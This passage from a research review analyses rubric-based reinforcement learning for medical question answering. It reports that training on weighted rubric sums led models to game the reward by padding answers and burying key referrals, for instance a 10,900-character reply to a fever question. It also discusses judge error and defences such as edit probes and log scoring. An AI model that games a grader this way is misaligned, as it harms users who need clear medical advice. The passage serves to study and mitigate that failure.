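| Weighted sum and one criterion on appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
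| Protocol-level rubric and the same criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

Training on the weighted sum of rubric scores raised coverage by 5.5 points and lowered appropriateness by 28. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the resulting model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. Neither halving the length limit nor tripling the weight of critical criteria helped much. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the model from learning.

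Protocol-level rubrics recovered about 11 of the 28 points. In medicine, they did no better than a single rating for the whole list, a method called implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues had already tried and that needs no grouping. But in science, grouping and rewriting the criteria made a clear difference.

The table also suggests that Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, missing criteria, is partly right. Adding one criterion to the plain sum, that the answer should stay in scope and suit the person asking, gained 8.2 points, almost as much as the 8.9 from grouping the existing criteria. Doing both gained the most. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* acknowledges that this test favors the added criterion, which is nearly the same as the consensus criteria.

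Before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how each reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Protocol-level rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key recommendation | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

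This check takes few resources, and anyone who plans to train on a rubric could run it first. It also exposes a weakness in the protocol-level rubric, which was designed to protect the most important advice. Removing that advice lowered the score by only 2.2 points, not much more than rewording changed it.

The measured harm from training depends on the judge. Appropriateness fell by 8 points according to a judge from the same family as the one used in training, and by 28 according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agrees with physicians slightly less than physicians agree with each other. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also compared whole answers without a rubric, and both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum. They disagreed about the protocol-level model, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred to the untrained model in 67% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 20%.

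The best medical result came from a simpler method, which trained a model to imitate the highest-scoring of six prepared answers to each prompt. This model reached 66.3% for appropriateness, with about the same coverage as the protocol-level model, but lost almost 6 points on medical exam questions. Imitation had failed badly in CLR-voyance, and the results probably differ because of the answers that each model learned to imitate.

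### Would criteria tied to later events prevent this?

None of these three studies used criteria based on a patient's later record, so their results apply to CLR-voyance only by inference.

Judge error would probably remain even with criteria based on the later record, because a language model still has to decide whether an answer meets them. Specific facts from the record may make that decision easier, as reference answers did for the judges in *Rubrics as Rewards*, but they may also introduce a new error. The CLR-voyance judge sees the reference answer and the later events behind it, so it could credit an answer for something that appears only in the reference. Nagar and colleagues could test this by having the judge grade the same answers with and without that information, then comparing both sets of verdicts with the physicians'.

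The choice of judge is another concern. When Mahmoud and colleagues screened possible training judges, Qwen3-30B-A3B passed 37.1% of medical criteria that the panel failed. CLR-voyance used Qwen3-32B, from the same family. Qwen3-32B's agreement with physicians suggests that it is a better judge than Qwen3-30B-A3B, but nobody has tested the two on the same answers.

Rubric omission could improve if the later record were used to remove criteria as well as add them. In the creatinine example, suppose the vancomycin level came back high and the kidneys recovered after the team cut the dose. An oracle that kept only what the record confirmed would drop the points for the other three causes. The long wrong answer would then score 3/11, or 0.27, and the short right one 11/11. But CLR-voyance doesn't instruct its oracle to do this. Strict pruning would also remove credit for sound reasoning, since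 a doctor should consider a blocked urinary tract even in a patient who turns out not to have one.

The patient's later record is a poor source of criteria for what an answer should leave out, because it mostly lists what the team did. It could support a penalty for a treatment that went wrong, but CLR-voyance keeps only successful hospital stays, which removes many such cases.

CLR-voyance-8B's long answers and large lead on completeness are consistent with rubric omission. Its 5-point gain on HealthBench is limited evidence of better answers, because the model Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a strong judge gained 10 points on HealthBench while judges without a rubric rated its answers worse. Physicians preferred CLR-voyance-8B to the untrained Qwen3-8B, which is evidence against rubric omission, but they decided quickly, which weakens that evidence. Having a judge from another model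 family compare checkpoints from the training run without a rubric would show whether quality stopped rising before the reward did.

Scoring against later events would discourage padding more effectively if the policy model had to give each possible cause a probability, with the total fixed at 100%. The log score would then be the natural log of the probability given to the cause that the record eventually confirmed. Spreading the probability evenly over four causes would score −1.39, while putting 70% on the right one would score −0.36, so a longer list would no longer improve the reward. A program could compute this score, which would remove judge error from that part of the reward. This would work only for questions that the record settles, which include few treatment decisions.
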